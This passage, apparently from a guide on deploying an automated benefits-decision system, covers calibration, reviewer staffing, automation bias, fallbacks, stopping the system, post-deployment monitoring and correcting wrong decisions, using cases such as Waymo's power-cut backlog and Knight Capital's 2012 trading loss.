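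An auditor can check calibration by grouping the sealed cases by stated confidence and counting the errors in each group. If 200 cases with a stated 5% chance of error contain 28 errors instead of the expected 10, the agency can treat a stated 5% as 14%. It should test this correction on new cases, because the first count may be partly due to chance.

Such a correction changes the numbers but leaves the cases in the same order, so it can't improve the curve. A system that reported a 2.8% chance of error for every renewal in the example would be perfectly calibrated overall but useless for escalation, because it would never pass a case to a person. The agency needs confidence figures that match the error rate and also separate hard cases from easy ones.

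Developers can estimate a language model's confidence by asking the model to state it, reading the probability the model assigns to its answer, or repeating the question and counting how often it gives the same answer. None of these estimates is guaranteed to match how often the model is right. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the model before and after the training that made it a usable assistant. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points, which is almost as large as the agency's threshold.

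*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a collection of very difficult academic questions, asked models to state how confident they were in their answers. The leading models of early 2025 got most of the questions wrong, often while stating high confidence. The test probably exaggerates the problem, because its makers kept only questions that leading models had failed. Newer models may do better on both tests, but good calibration on exam questions wouldn't show that a model is well calibrated on payslips. The agency has to measure calibration on its own renewals, and again after any change of model.

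### How many reviewers the agency needs

At 92% coverage the system escalates 800 renewals a week, or 8% of them, a figure unrelated to the 8% threshold. Reviewing them takes 160 hours a week at 12 minutes each. A full-time reviewer has perhaps 30 hours a week for cases after meetings, training and leave, so the work needs 5.3 reviewers and the agency should employ six. With five, the backlog would grow by 50 cases a week, which is easy to miss in the first month but adds up to 600 cases after three months.

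The escalation rate matters far more than the minutes per case. If the agency escalated 28% of cases, as Utah's prescription pilot did, it would need 19 reviewers.

Escalations also tend to arrive together, because one cause can affect many cases. If the payroll feed fails, the system can't check thousands of payslips, and escalations might triple to 2,400 in a week. Reviewing them would take 480 hours, a week's work for 16 reviewers. The six reviewers can clear 900, which leaves 1,500 waiting. When the feed recovers, they have room for only 100 extra cases a week, so the backlog takes 15 weeks to clear. The agency could train ten other caseworkers to step in, or extend the affected payments while people wait.

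### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

Waymo's driverless taxis can request confirmation from a remote employee in uncertain situations. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

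Waymo (2026) gave its regulator a more detailed account. The first signals failed around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual volume and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after over 96% of those stops. Waymo points out that the count includes stops caused by ordinary traffic rather than dark signals.

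The city's account, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), describes how the delays affected other people. The city identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers also had to wait to reach a person at Waymo. They called its hotline for first responders 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold.

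Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved by hand, while the city documented at least four. The city concedes that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut in its records.

Most of the incident reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. Stopping new rides didn't clear the cars already on the street. The agency would have a similar problem if it switched off its system while 900 renewals were half-processed.

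Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution early in its deployment and was now adapting them to its current scale. Requests that are easy to handle from 50 cars can overwhelm the staff when they come from 800. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. That is plenty if the cars need help at different times. The figure is from after the power cut, so it doesn't show how many assistants were on duty that evening.

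Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a whole area as blacked out so that its cars send fewer requests. The second measure would suit the agency too. If the payroll feed fails, a manager could make one decision for all the affected claimants, such as extending their payments for two weeks, instead of six people answering 2,400 questions. This kind of measure reduces human checking just when conditions are unusual, so someone has to decide beforehand which requests the system may stop sending.

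### Whether the person catches the mistake

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When a suggestion was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, regardless of experience.

In the agency's example, the system's answers would be wrong in 160 of the 800 escalated cases. If reviewers see those answers and accept half of the wrong ones, 80 errors remain, compared with the 24 in the cost table. The agency would still be paying for six reviewers, but they would catch far fewer errors than it had calculated.

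A high rate of agreement can't show whether people are simply deferring to a system. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation 95% of the time. Planted errors, like those the agency uses at the approval stage, could show whether the officers were deferring to it.

Several of the EDPS's other assumptions concern the conditions in which reviewers work. Its examples include these:

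| What organisations assumed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Staff can overrule the system | In Poland, some local managers discouraged or banned changes to an algorithm's classification of job seekers |
| Staff will want to find errors | Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, targets favoured the number of debt notices over their accuracy |
| Staff will be ready to step in | The safety driver of an Uber test car was watching a television show when it killed a pedestrian in 2018 |
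| Explanations help staff spot errors | In a study of 220 clinicians, simple explanations attached to wrong recommendations led to worse choices of treatment |
| Staff can make up for a weak system | Many doctors lacked the time or tools to challenge IBM's cancer treatment software |

Management caused the problem in the first two cases, so better software wouldn't have helped. If an agency tracks how many cases reviewers close per hour and questions them every time they overrule the system, they will agree with it.

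People can also lose the skill that makes their review useful. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The 95% interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

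This result is worrying, but it doesn't prove that the AI weakened the doctors' skills. The study didn't randomly assign patients to the two periods, so the patients or the workload may have changed. It also followed a small number of doctors for a short time. A longer study that tested the same doctors repeatedly, with and without the AI, would be more convincing.

The agency has reason to watch for the same effect, because reviewers who see only escalated cases get no practice on ordinary ones. The 500 renewals a week it reserves for caseworkers should help. The agency could also have caseworkers decide 200 sealed cases a year without the software. If their error rate rose from 3% to 5%, a week of fully manual processing would produce 500 errors instead of 300.

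### Ways to keep reviewers alert

For escalated renewals, the most useful measure is probably to have reviewers decide before they see the system's answer. The screen can show the documents and the reason for the escalation, such as a conflict between two income figures, and hide the proposed answer until the reviewer has recorded her own. EDPS reports that some radiologists work this way and that it can reduce automation bias. It adds almost no work, since the reviewer has to read the file anyway. The method doesn't suit decisions someone has to make in seconds.

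It also produces a record of when reviewers change their answer after seeing the system's. If that happens in 60 cases a month, an adjudicator can check how often the change improved the answer.

Planted errors work best where real ones are rare. A reviewer who checks 150 automatic decisions a week at an error rate of 1.3% has about two mistakes to find, and her attention is likely to drift. Airport security has long had the same problem, since few bags contain a weapon. Threat Image Projection inserts fictional weapons into the X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately shows the screener whether she caught them. Five planted errors a week would give the agency's reviewer about seven mistakes to find instead of two. The planted errors should resemble the system's real mistakes, because reviewers soon learn to recognise crude ones.

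Training can also help. The EDPS cites research in which people who had seen a system fail during training were less inclined to trust it blindly.

A second reviewer is the most expensive safeguard. If two people each catch 60% of wrong answers and work independently, together they catch 84%. A second reviewer who sees the first decision may just agree with it, so in high-stakes cases the agency should have her decide without seeing it. The agency could reserve second reviews for escalated refusals, where a mistake does the most harm.

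### Three kinds of fallback

When the agency can't trust the system at all, it can process the cases manually, apply a safe default, or stop everything.

Manual processing gives claimants real decisions, but the agency soon runs short of caseworkers. If the remaining caseworkers can clear only 3,000 of the 10,000 weekly renewals, as in the earlier example, the agency has to choose which to process first. It would be better to start with claimants whose payments are about to end than to follow the order of arrival.

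A safe default is an action that the agency takes without deciding the case. For renewals, the agency could continue every payment at the current rate until a caseworker gets to the file. Suppose the benefit is 100 a week and one claimant in ten isn't entitled to it. Extending 7,000 undecided claims would mean paying 70,000 a week to people who aren't entitled to the money. If payments lapsed instead, 6,300 entitled claimants would lose their income. The extension has to run in the payment system so that it still works when the decision software is off.

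The safe fallback depends on the service. A stationary car is safe for its passenger but can still block an ambulance. A prescription service cannot safely renew every prescription or refuse them all, so it might do best to provide a few days' supply and arrange a call from a pharmacist.

In a full stop, no new letters go out and no payment records change. The agency needs this when the system is doing harm, for example by sending refusals to the wrong people. The stop must also hold back letters already in the print queue. It shouldn't interrupt regular payments to existing claimants, which is a danger if one switch controls both.

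### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a large American stockbroker whose software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges, using fixed code with no machine learning. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) sets out what went wrong on 1 August 2012. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

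In the days before, a technician had installed new code on seven of eight servers and missed the eighth, and nobody checked his work. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once activated it. Programmers had also moved the part that counted completed trades, so the old function could no longer detect when an order was full. When the market opened, it kept sending orders.

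Knight's software turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. The company lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

From 8.01 a.m., Knight's systems sent 97 automatic e-mails that mentioned the fault, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read messages of that kind. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a screen that didn't display the limits.

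According to the SEC, Knight had no procedure for halting the software when it malfunctioned and no guidance on when to disconnect it from the market. Staff looked for the cause while the software kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers then began making the same error as the eighth.

An agency should therefore stop the system before diagnosing the problem. The official on duty needs the authority to stop it without a meeting, and colleagues shouldn't blame her for a false alarm. A needless stop of one hour would delay about 250 renewals. The agency shouldn't revert to an earlier version of the software instead of stopping, since the old version may not fit the current rules or data. If benefit rates changed in April, last year's version would apply the wrong rates to everybody.

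The SEC also suggests a check that the agency could easily copy. Knight could have compared the orders leaving its software with those that had come in. If 2,000 renewals come in and 2,600 letters go out, something has gone wrong, and nobody needs to understand the model to see it. (Which alarms should trigger a stop is a matter for monitoring.)

SEC (2013) announced a settlement of $12 million, which was small beside the trading loss.

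### Rehearsing a failure

A rehearsal can begin with a discussion around a table. Managers read out a scenario, such as a broken payroll feed on the last Monday of the month, and each person explains what they would do and who they would call. This takes an afternoon and tends to uncover missing phone numbers and cases where two people each thought the other was in charge. After the power cut, SFMTA asked that driverless car companies hold such exercises with the city, test their plans on the road where requested, and update the plans as their fleets grow.

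But talking can't show whether the switch works. For that the agency has to turn the system off on an ordinary working day, preferably when its most experienced manager is away. It might set these conditions for a pass:

| What the agency measures | Condition for passing |
|---|---|
| Time from the order to the last letter sent | At most 10 minutes |
| Renewals unaccounted for | None: every case is decided, waiting or extended |
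| Payments that lapse because of the stop | None |
| Cases each caseworker clears | Within 10% of the number in the staffing plan |
| Time to restart, including checks | At most one working day |

A one-day drill in which staff handle 2,000 renewals manually costs 40,000 in reviews, if the agency can find enough people to do them. If it can't, it learns about the shortage before a real failure. The agency should repeat the drill twice a year and after any large cut in staff, because a fallback that worked with 60 caseworkers may not work with 25.

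Rehearsals can themselves cause failures. In October 2011 Knight used test data in a weekend disaster-recovery exercise. One of its trading desks mistakenly kept using the data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC faulted Knight for fixing only that problem without asking what other faulty orders its systems could send. The agency should mark its test cases clearly and confirm that it has removed them before the system restarts.

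### The right to contest a decision

All the safeguards so far depend on the agency noticing that something is wrong. The claimant in the overtime case knows it as soon as she opens the letter, provided it contains more detail than "Your income is above the limit." If it also gives the income figure the system used and the two payslips it came from, she can see that the system treated a one-off payment as regular pay.

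*Safeguards for automated decision-making*, Article 22C of the UK's data protection law, requires an organisation to give people information about any significant decision it makes about them solely by automated means. The organisation must also let them give their side, obtain human intervention and contest the result. *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, says the human reviewer needs the training, authority and discretion to change the decision. The reviewer should also have all the data the system used and consider any new evidence from the person affected.

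The ICO doesn't count an agency's own spot checks as this kind of review, because the person affected has to be able to start the review herself. An agency that rereads 500 random cases a week would still have to give the overtime claimant a review if her file wasn't among them.

The organisation must respond without undue delay and within a month, with up to two more months for complex or multiple requests. The agency continues payments for 28 days after a refusal, so if the claimant takes two weeks to contest the refusal and the agency uses its full month, she goes without money for about two weeks even if she wins. The agency should keep paying anyone who contests a refusal until the review is over.

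These reviews also need staff. If a fifth of the 990 weekly refusals were challenged and each review took half an hour, the reviews would take 99 hours a week and require more than three reviewers in addition to the six. A faulty update would increase both escalations and challenges, with the challenges arriving a week or two later.

The ICO wants organisations to analyse the results, because frequent reversals may point to a fault in the system. A low number of reversals, like a low number of appeals, proves little. The agency can make decisions easier to challenge by printing a phone number on the letter and accepting challenges in the claimant's own words.

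Some organisations may not realise that these duties apply to them. The ICO talked to 30 employers and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions in recruitment, as quoted in Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. If a manager approves a ranked list without reading the applications, the decision is automated in substance, and a rejected applicant is entitled to the safeguards.

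The four safeguards are already law, but the details of the guidance may still change. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is a draft that will inform a statutory code of practice. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the consultation closed on 29 May 2026 and that the code isn't likely to take effect until 2027.

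## Monitoring after the handover and withdrawing authority

The agency's system now decides most renewals alone, and caseworkers review 500 of its decisions a week, chosen at random. The tests that justified this arrangement covered one version of the software, one edition of the rules and last spring's claimants. All of these can change without anyone at the agency noticing. The agency therefore has to keep measuring the system's performance and decide in advance which results will lead it to withdraw the system's authority.

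### What to record for each decision

Suppose a claimant asks in June why the system refused her renewal in March. The supplier has updated the model since then, so running her payslips through the current version won't answer her question. Even the March version might give a different answer the second time, because AI systems can respond differently to identical inputs (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). Their report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, draws on three workshops and 87 papers.

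The agency needs a record that the system saved in March, with at least these items:

| Item | In her case |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Copies of her form and both payslips, and the employer's payroll figure on that day |
| What the system read | Income of 1,420, including 300 of overtime |
| Versions | Model 4.2, the instructions of 3 March, the 2026 entitlement rules |
| Output | "Refuse", the reason, and a stated 4% chance of error |
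| Escalation | None (otherwise, who decided and what she answered) |
| Effect | Letter sent on 12 March; payments ended on 9 April |
| Later correction | Refusal withdrawn on 20 June because the system had treated overtime as regular pay |

The agency needs to log its order to end a payment separately from the payment system's confirmation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes how a program can crash after an outside action happens but before recording it, and may then repeat the action when it restarts. The guide also ties each check's result to the versions of the item and the checker. For the agency, this means noting which edition of the entitlement rules each reviewer used.

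Rao and colleagues report that logs are often scattered across several systems. The document reader, the model and the payment system may each keep their own, so they should all use the same case number. Once a month, someone outside the team could pick 20 old decisions and try to reconstruct each one from the records alone.

These records hold half a million people's payslips a year. The agency should restrict who can open them and delete them once the time for challenges and corrections has passed.

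### Why complaints and appeals miss most errors

In the week shown in the table at the start, the system made 100 wrong approvals and 90 wrong refusals. People who receive money they aren't entitled to seldom complain, so appeals could reveal at most 90 of the 190 errors. Most people who are refused don't appeal either.

American health insurers require prior authorisation for many treatments, meaning that they must agree to pay beforehand. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of denials by the private insurers in Medicare, the public programme for older people. If wrongly refused claimants appealed at that rate, the agency would learn of about ten of its 190 errors.

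The insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials that people appealed. The share of all denials that were wrong may be lower, because the people who appeal may have the strongest cases. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) points out that an insurer may also reverse a denial because the doctor has since sent a missing document. In that later analysis of 2025 data from the largest insurers, the reversal rate in the same programme ranged from 40% at one company to over 90% at another. Insurers don't have to publish the number of appeals. The agency should publish it, because a company that reports a 0% reversal rate may have rejected every appeal or received none.

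A sudden rise in appeals is still a useful warning of wrong refusals. But to know the system's error rate, the agency has to keep sending a random sample of automated cases, including approvals, to reviewers who can't see the system's decisions. The agency should choose the sample after the system has decided, so that the system can't treat those cases differently.

As in shadow running, an adjudicator has to settle the disagreements. Otherwise the caseworkers' own mistakes, about 15 in a sample of 500, would usually be enough to trigger the 12-error limit.

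### Drift in the cases, the answers and the system

The error rate can rise for three quite different reasons, and each gives a different signal.

| What changes | Example | Where the agency sees it first |
|---|---|---|
| The cases | A factory closes and many more claimants change jobs | Counts of each type of case, within days |
| The right answer for a given case | A new rule excludes one-off overtime from income | Blind review under the new rule |
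| The system | The supplier replaces the model overnight | Old test cases that now get different answers |

In the earlier sample, the system erred in 1% of cases where the claimant had kept the same job and 20% where the claimant had changed jobs. With 200 job-changers among 10,000 claimants, it made about 138 errors a week. If the factory closure raises the number of job-changers to 1,000 of the 10,000, it will make about 290, even though its error rate for each group is unchanged. The agency can detect the increase in job-changers without reviewing any decisions.

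When the overtime rule changes, the payslips look the same as before, so a program that checks only incoming documents won't detect the change. Reviewers will notice the errors only if they apply the new rule, which nobody had built into the Australian system described earlier.

The agency can detect a change in the system by running the same 200 old cases through it every night and comparing the answers with the stored answers. With a language model, one or two answers may differ by chance. If 15 differ, somebody has probably altered the model, its instructions or a data feed.

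*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that monitors should test separately for changes in the data and for worse performance. Separate tests make sense because many changes in the data are harmless. A redesigned form, for example, can alter every document without causing a wrong decision. Watching many figures at once also produces false alarms, just as comparing many groups does in an audit. Changes in the data should therefore prompt extra reviews, and the results of those reviews should determine whether the system loses authority.

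### Answers that arrive late

Some errors come to light only when tax records arrive a year later, which makes recent decisions look better than older ones. Suppose the agency learns of 20% of the errors it will eventually find within a month of the decision, and 70% within six months. If it has found 14 errors from a week in September after six months, and 10 from a week in February after one month, the eventual totals will be about 20 for September and 50 for February. The agency should compare weeks at the same age, for example by counting the errors it found within 30 days of each decision.

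Late answers may also be about software that the agency no longer uses. Rao and colleagues list missing or delayed correct answers among the main barriers to monitoring. Blind review gives an answer within days, and the agency can later check the tax records to see how often the reviewers were right about income.

### How long detection takes

If the true error rate jumps from 2% to 5%, the system makes 500 errors a week instead of 200. An agency that reviews 500 random decisions a week would almost certainly find at least 12 errors in the first week. But those reviews cost 10,000 a week, and after a year without problems someone will propose cutting them to 50 reviews a week.

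With only 50 reviews a week, the agency might set the alarm at five errors. At the old error rate of 2%, the alarm would sound in about 0.3% of weeks, or roughly one false alarm every six years. If the rate rose to 5%, it would sound in only about 10% of weeks. An alarm with a chance *q* of sounding each week takes an average of 1/*q* weeks to sound, so the agency would detect the increase after about ten weeks on average. The chance that the alarm still hasn't sounded after 20 weeks is roughly one in nine.

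| Random reviews a week | Alarm at | False alarms at 2% | Chance of detection each week at 5% | Average wait | Extra errors by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 errors | 0.3% of weeks | 10% | About 10 weeks | About 2,900 |
| 200 | 10 errors | 0.7% of weeks | 55% | About 2 weeks | About 550 |

The larger sample costs 3,000 more a week, or 156,000 a year. It shortens the average wait by nearly eight weeks, which saves about 940,000 if there are 300 extra errors a week and each costs 400. The larger sample pays for itself if the error rate jumps like this at least once every six years.

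Simple counts can reveal large faults sooner. On an ordinary day the system refuses about 200 of 2,000 renewals, and chance alone would rarely push that above 240. A day with 280 refusals is reason enough for a phone call that afternoon. The count can't reveal a fault that replaces 50 correct refusals with 50 wrong ones.

### Cumulative-sum charts

An alarm based on each week's sample alone leaves out useful evidence from earlier weeks. Suppose four weekly samples of 50 decisions contain 3, 2, 4 and 3 errors. An alarm set at five errors a week would not go off, even though the samples together contain 12 errors in 200 decisions, or 6%.

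A cumulative-sum chart keeps a running total. Each week the agency adds the number of errors it found and subtracts an allowance, and it never lets the total fall below zero. With *x* for this week's errors and an allowance of 2, the new total is

*S*(new) = max(0, *S*(old) + *x* − 2)

At an error rate of 2%, a sample of 50 contains one error on average, so the total usually stays near zero. At 5%, it contains 2.5 on average, so the total tends to climb. In the example, the total is 1, 1, 3 and then 4, so an alarm set at 4 sounds in the fourth week.

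With these settings, the chart detects the jump from 2% to 5% in about seven weeks on average instead of ten, and it gives a false alarm only about once in 12 years, half as often as the weekly rule. The running total can't fall below zero because a long run of good weeks would otherwise make it negative, and a new fault would then take longer to detect.

The chart is most useful where samples must be small. The agency could review 50 decisions a week about claimants who use interpreters and keep a separate running total for those decisions. It should restart the total after every update to the system, since the old version's errors don't count against the new one.

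### Updates and change control plans

An approval covers one version, but not every change requires a full audit. The agency can list in advance what each change puts in doubt:

| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| New model, or new instructions to it | Both harm ceilings, the confidence figures and resistance to attack, then shadow running again |
| New escalation threshold | The cases that the system would now decide, and the number of reviewers |
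| New entitlement rule | Claims under that rule, after reviewers have decided the affected reference cases again |
| New data feed | The cases that use it, in shadow running |
| New wording in letters | Whether claimants understand them |

A quick way to compare two versions is to run both on the same cases. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends this item-by-item comparison because it estimates the difference more precisely than two separate totals do. Suppose the old and new versions decide 2,000 renewals and give different answers in 60. An adjudicator finds the new version right in 40 of those and the old one right in 20. The update lowers the error rate by one percentage point. But at 10,000 renewals a week, about 100 claimants who would have received a correct decision will now receive a wrong one. If most of them use interpreters, the agency should reject the update despite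 the better average. (This comparison can't reveal mistakes that both versions make, so it doesn't replace the audit.)

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a manufacturer to get new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. With a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer can get certain future changes authorised along with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance for devices that use AI. It recommends that the plan describe the planned changes, explain how they will be developed, tested and introduced, and assess their impact.

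An earlier edition of the FDA's guidance says that a plan for changing a device should contain a short, specific list of changes. The manufacturer should state how often it expects to make them, whether software will make them automatically, and whether they will be the same at every hospital. For example, a manufacturer might retrain a model on more images from the same kind of patient, or add a new make of scanner. Each change needs its own test, with a pass mark set in advance. The plan can't give the device a new intended use, and changing the plan itself generally requires another review.

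If a retrained version fails to meet the pass mark and the manufacturer releases it anyway, the manufacturer has deviated from the plan. The FDA could then treat the device as adulterated and misbranded and seize it.

The agency could write a similar plan into its contract. For example, the supplier could retrain the document reader on new payslip layouts every three months, as long as the new version makes no more than 12 errors in 1,000 random cases and does no worse for people who use interpreters. A new underlying model would fall outside the plan and need a new signature. The contract should also require the supplier to give 30 days' notice of any change and keep the old version available during the tests. One participant in NIST's workshops said it was hard to keep up with vendors' rapid releases, and if an agency can't refuse an update, the supplier can change the approved system without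 its consent.

A change control plan covers only changes that somebody foresaw and chose to make. It gives no protection when claimants' circumstances or the law change, so the weekly reviews have to continue.

### How often organisations monitor their systems

Some of the best figures on monitoring come from a 2024 survey of US hospitals, reported in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025). Among hospitals that used predictive AI, 79% said they evaluated or monitored at least some models after introducing them, but only 58% did so for all or most models. Another 18% answered "don't know". These figures may overstate how much monitoring hospitals do, because about half the hospitals didn't respond and a single check soon after launch could count as evaluation.

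Suppliers seem to plan for monitoring after deployment much less often. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found such a plan in only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA. The two percentages measure different things, but together they suggest that hospitals often can't rely on suppliers to monitor the tools.

Automated systems have problems in use often enough to justify monitoring them. *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners, who often struggled with worsening performance, slow responses and security violations. They wanted better tools for monitoring performance and fairness, and advice on fixing the problems they found.

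An agency that buys a monitoring product should ask what it has detected. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of academic and industry sources, found that most sources on monitoring generative AI claim real-world use without evaluating the monitoring. One vendor, for example, claims more than 4,000 teams as users. Existing evaluations cover technical detection much more than whether monitoring improves results for the people or businesses involved. The agency can run its own test by planting wrong decisions in copies of the weekly samples and counting the weeks until the alarm sounds.

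Official guidance doesn't yet provide a standard. Rao and colleagues collected problems rather than solutions. Participants in their workshops said it was often unclear what to measure or what to do after detecting an anomaly, and they asked for thresholds that would trigger a review or a correction. For now, an agency has to set these thresholds itself.

### Triggers for withdrawing authority

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes a list of interview questions for an organisation's leaders. Two of them are who monitors the system and what would cause them to shut it down. The agency should be able to answer both from a single page:

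| What the agency finds | What happens | Who orders it |
|---|---|---|
| The running total for one group of claimants reaches its limit | That group leaves the scope | The head of the review team |
| 12 or more errors in a weekly sample of 500 | Caseworkers review every decision afterwards | Nobody; it happens automatically |
| More than 7 wrong refusals in a sample of 300 | Caseworkers approve every refusal before it goes out | Nobody; it happens automatically |
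| The supplier has changed the model without notice | Caseworkers approve every decision until the retest | Nobody; it happens automatically |
| Money goes to the wrong accounts, or the law no longer allows the decisions | The system stops | Any official on duty |

Narrowing the system's scope is often the cheapest response. In the earlier example, the system makes 40 errors a week on 200 job-changers, which cost 16,000. If caseworkers decided those cases instead, their reviews would cost 4,000 and they would make about six errors, costing another 2,400. The agency would save about 9,600 a week, and the other 9,800 claimants would notice no difference.

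After an alarm, managers can reasonably take a few days to check whether the reviewers made a mistake, but caseworkers should review every decision in the meantime. Repeated alarms may mean only that the system is too close to the 2% ceiling. The agency should then improve the system or narrow its scope, since raising the limit would leave claimants with the same errors and less warning.

Any official on duty can stop the system, but only the head of benefits should be able to restart it, and the supplier shouldn't have a vote in that decision. Before restarting the system, she should see the cause of the fault, the results of the retest and a plan for the people the fault affected.

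### Finding and correcting past decisions

An alarm shows that the system is making too many mistakes now, but not when they began. The nightly runs of old test cases can often show when the fault started, because the answers change on the day the system changes. If the law or the caseload changed instead, the agency has to work backwards through the random reviews to find the date.

Suppose the fault lasted ten weeks and caused 3,000 extra errors among 100,000 decisions. Reviewing all 100,000 decisions would cost 2 million. The records show that the new version misread overtime, and that 6,000 of the decisions involved overtime pay. Caseworkers can review only those for 120,000.

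The agency should then check whether it has found everyone affected by the fault. If caseworkers check a random sample of 300 of the other 94,000 decisions and find no sign of the fault, its rate could still be as high as 1% under the 3/*n* rule, which would mean up to 940 more people. Checking 3,000 decisions would cost 60,000 and, if caseworkers again found no sign of the fault, would lower that limit to 94 people.

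Claimants shouldn't have to appeal to benefit from the correction. Michigan reversed about 44,000 fraud penalties against people who had never appealed. The agency should restore payments to everyone it wrongly refused, pay the arrears, and tell any other office that acted on the refusal, such as a housing department. It should also ask whether the lost income caused further costs, such as late fees on rent.

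Wrong approvals are harder to correct fairly. A claimant who reported her income truthfully and received 100 a week for ten weeks now owes 1,000 because of the agency's mistake. The agency can stop future payments after giving her notice, but a person should decide whether to ask for the money back. The law may allow the agency to waive the debt.

The agency should record each correction beside the original decision without overwriting it. If the supplier later trains a new version on past decisions without the corrections, that version may learn the same mistake.
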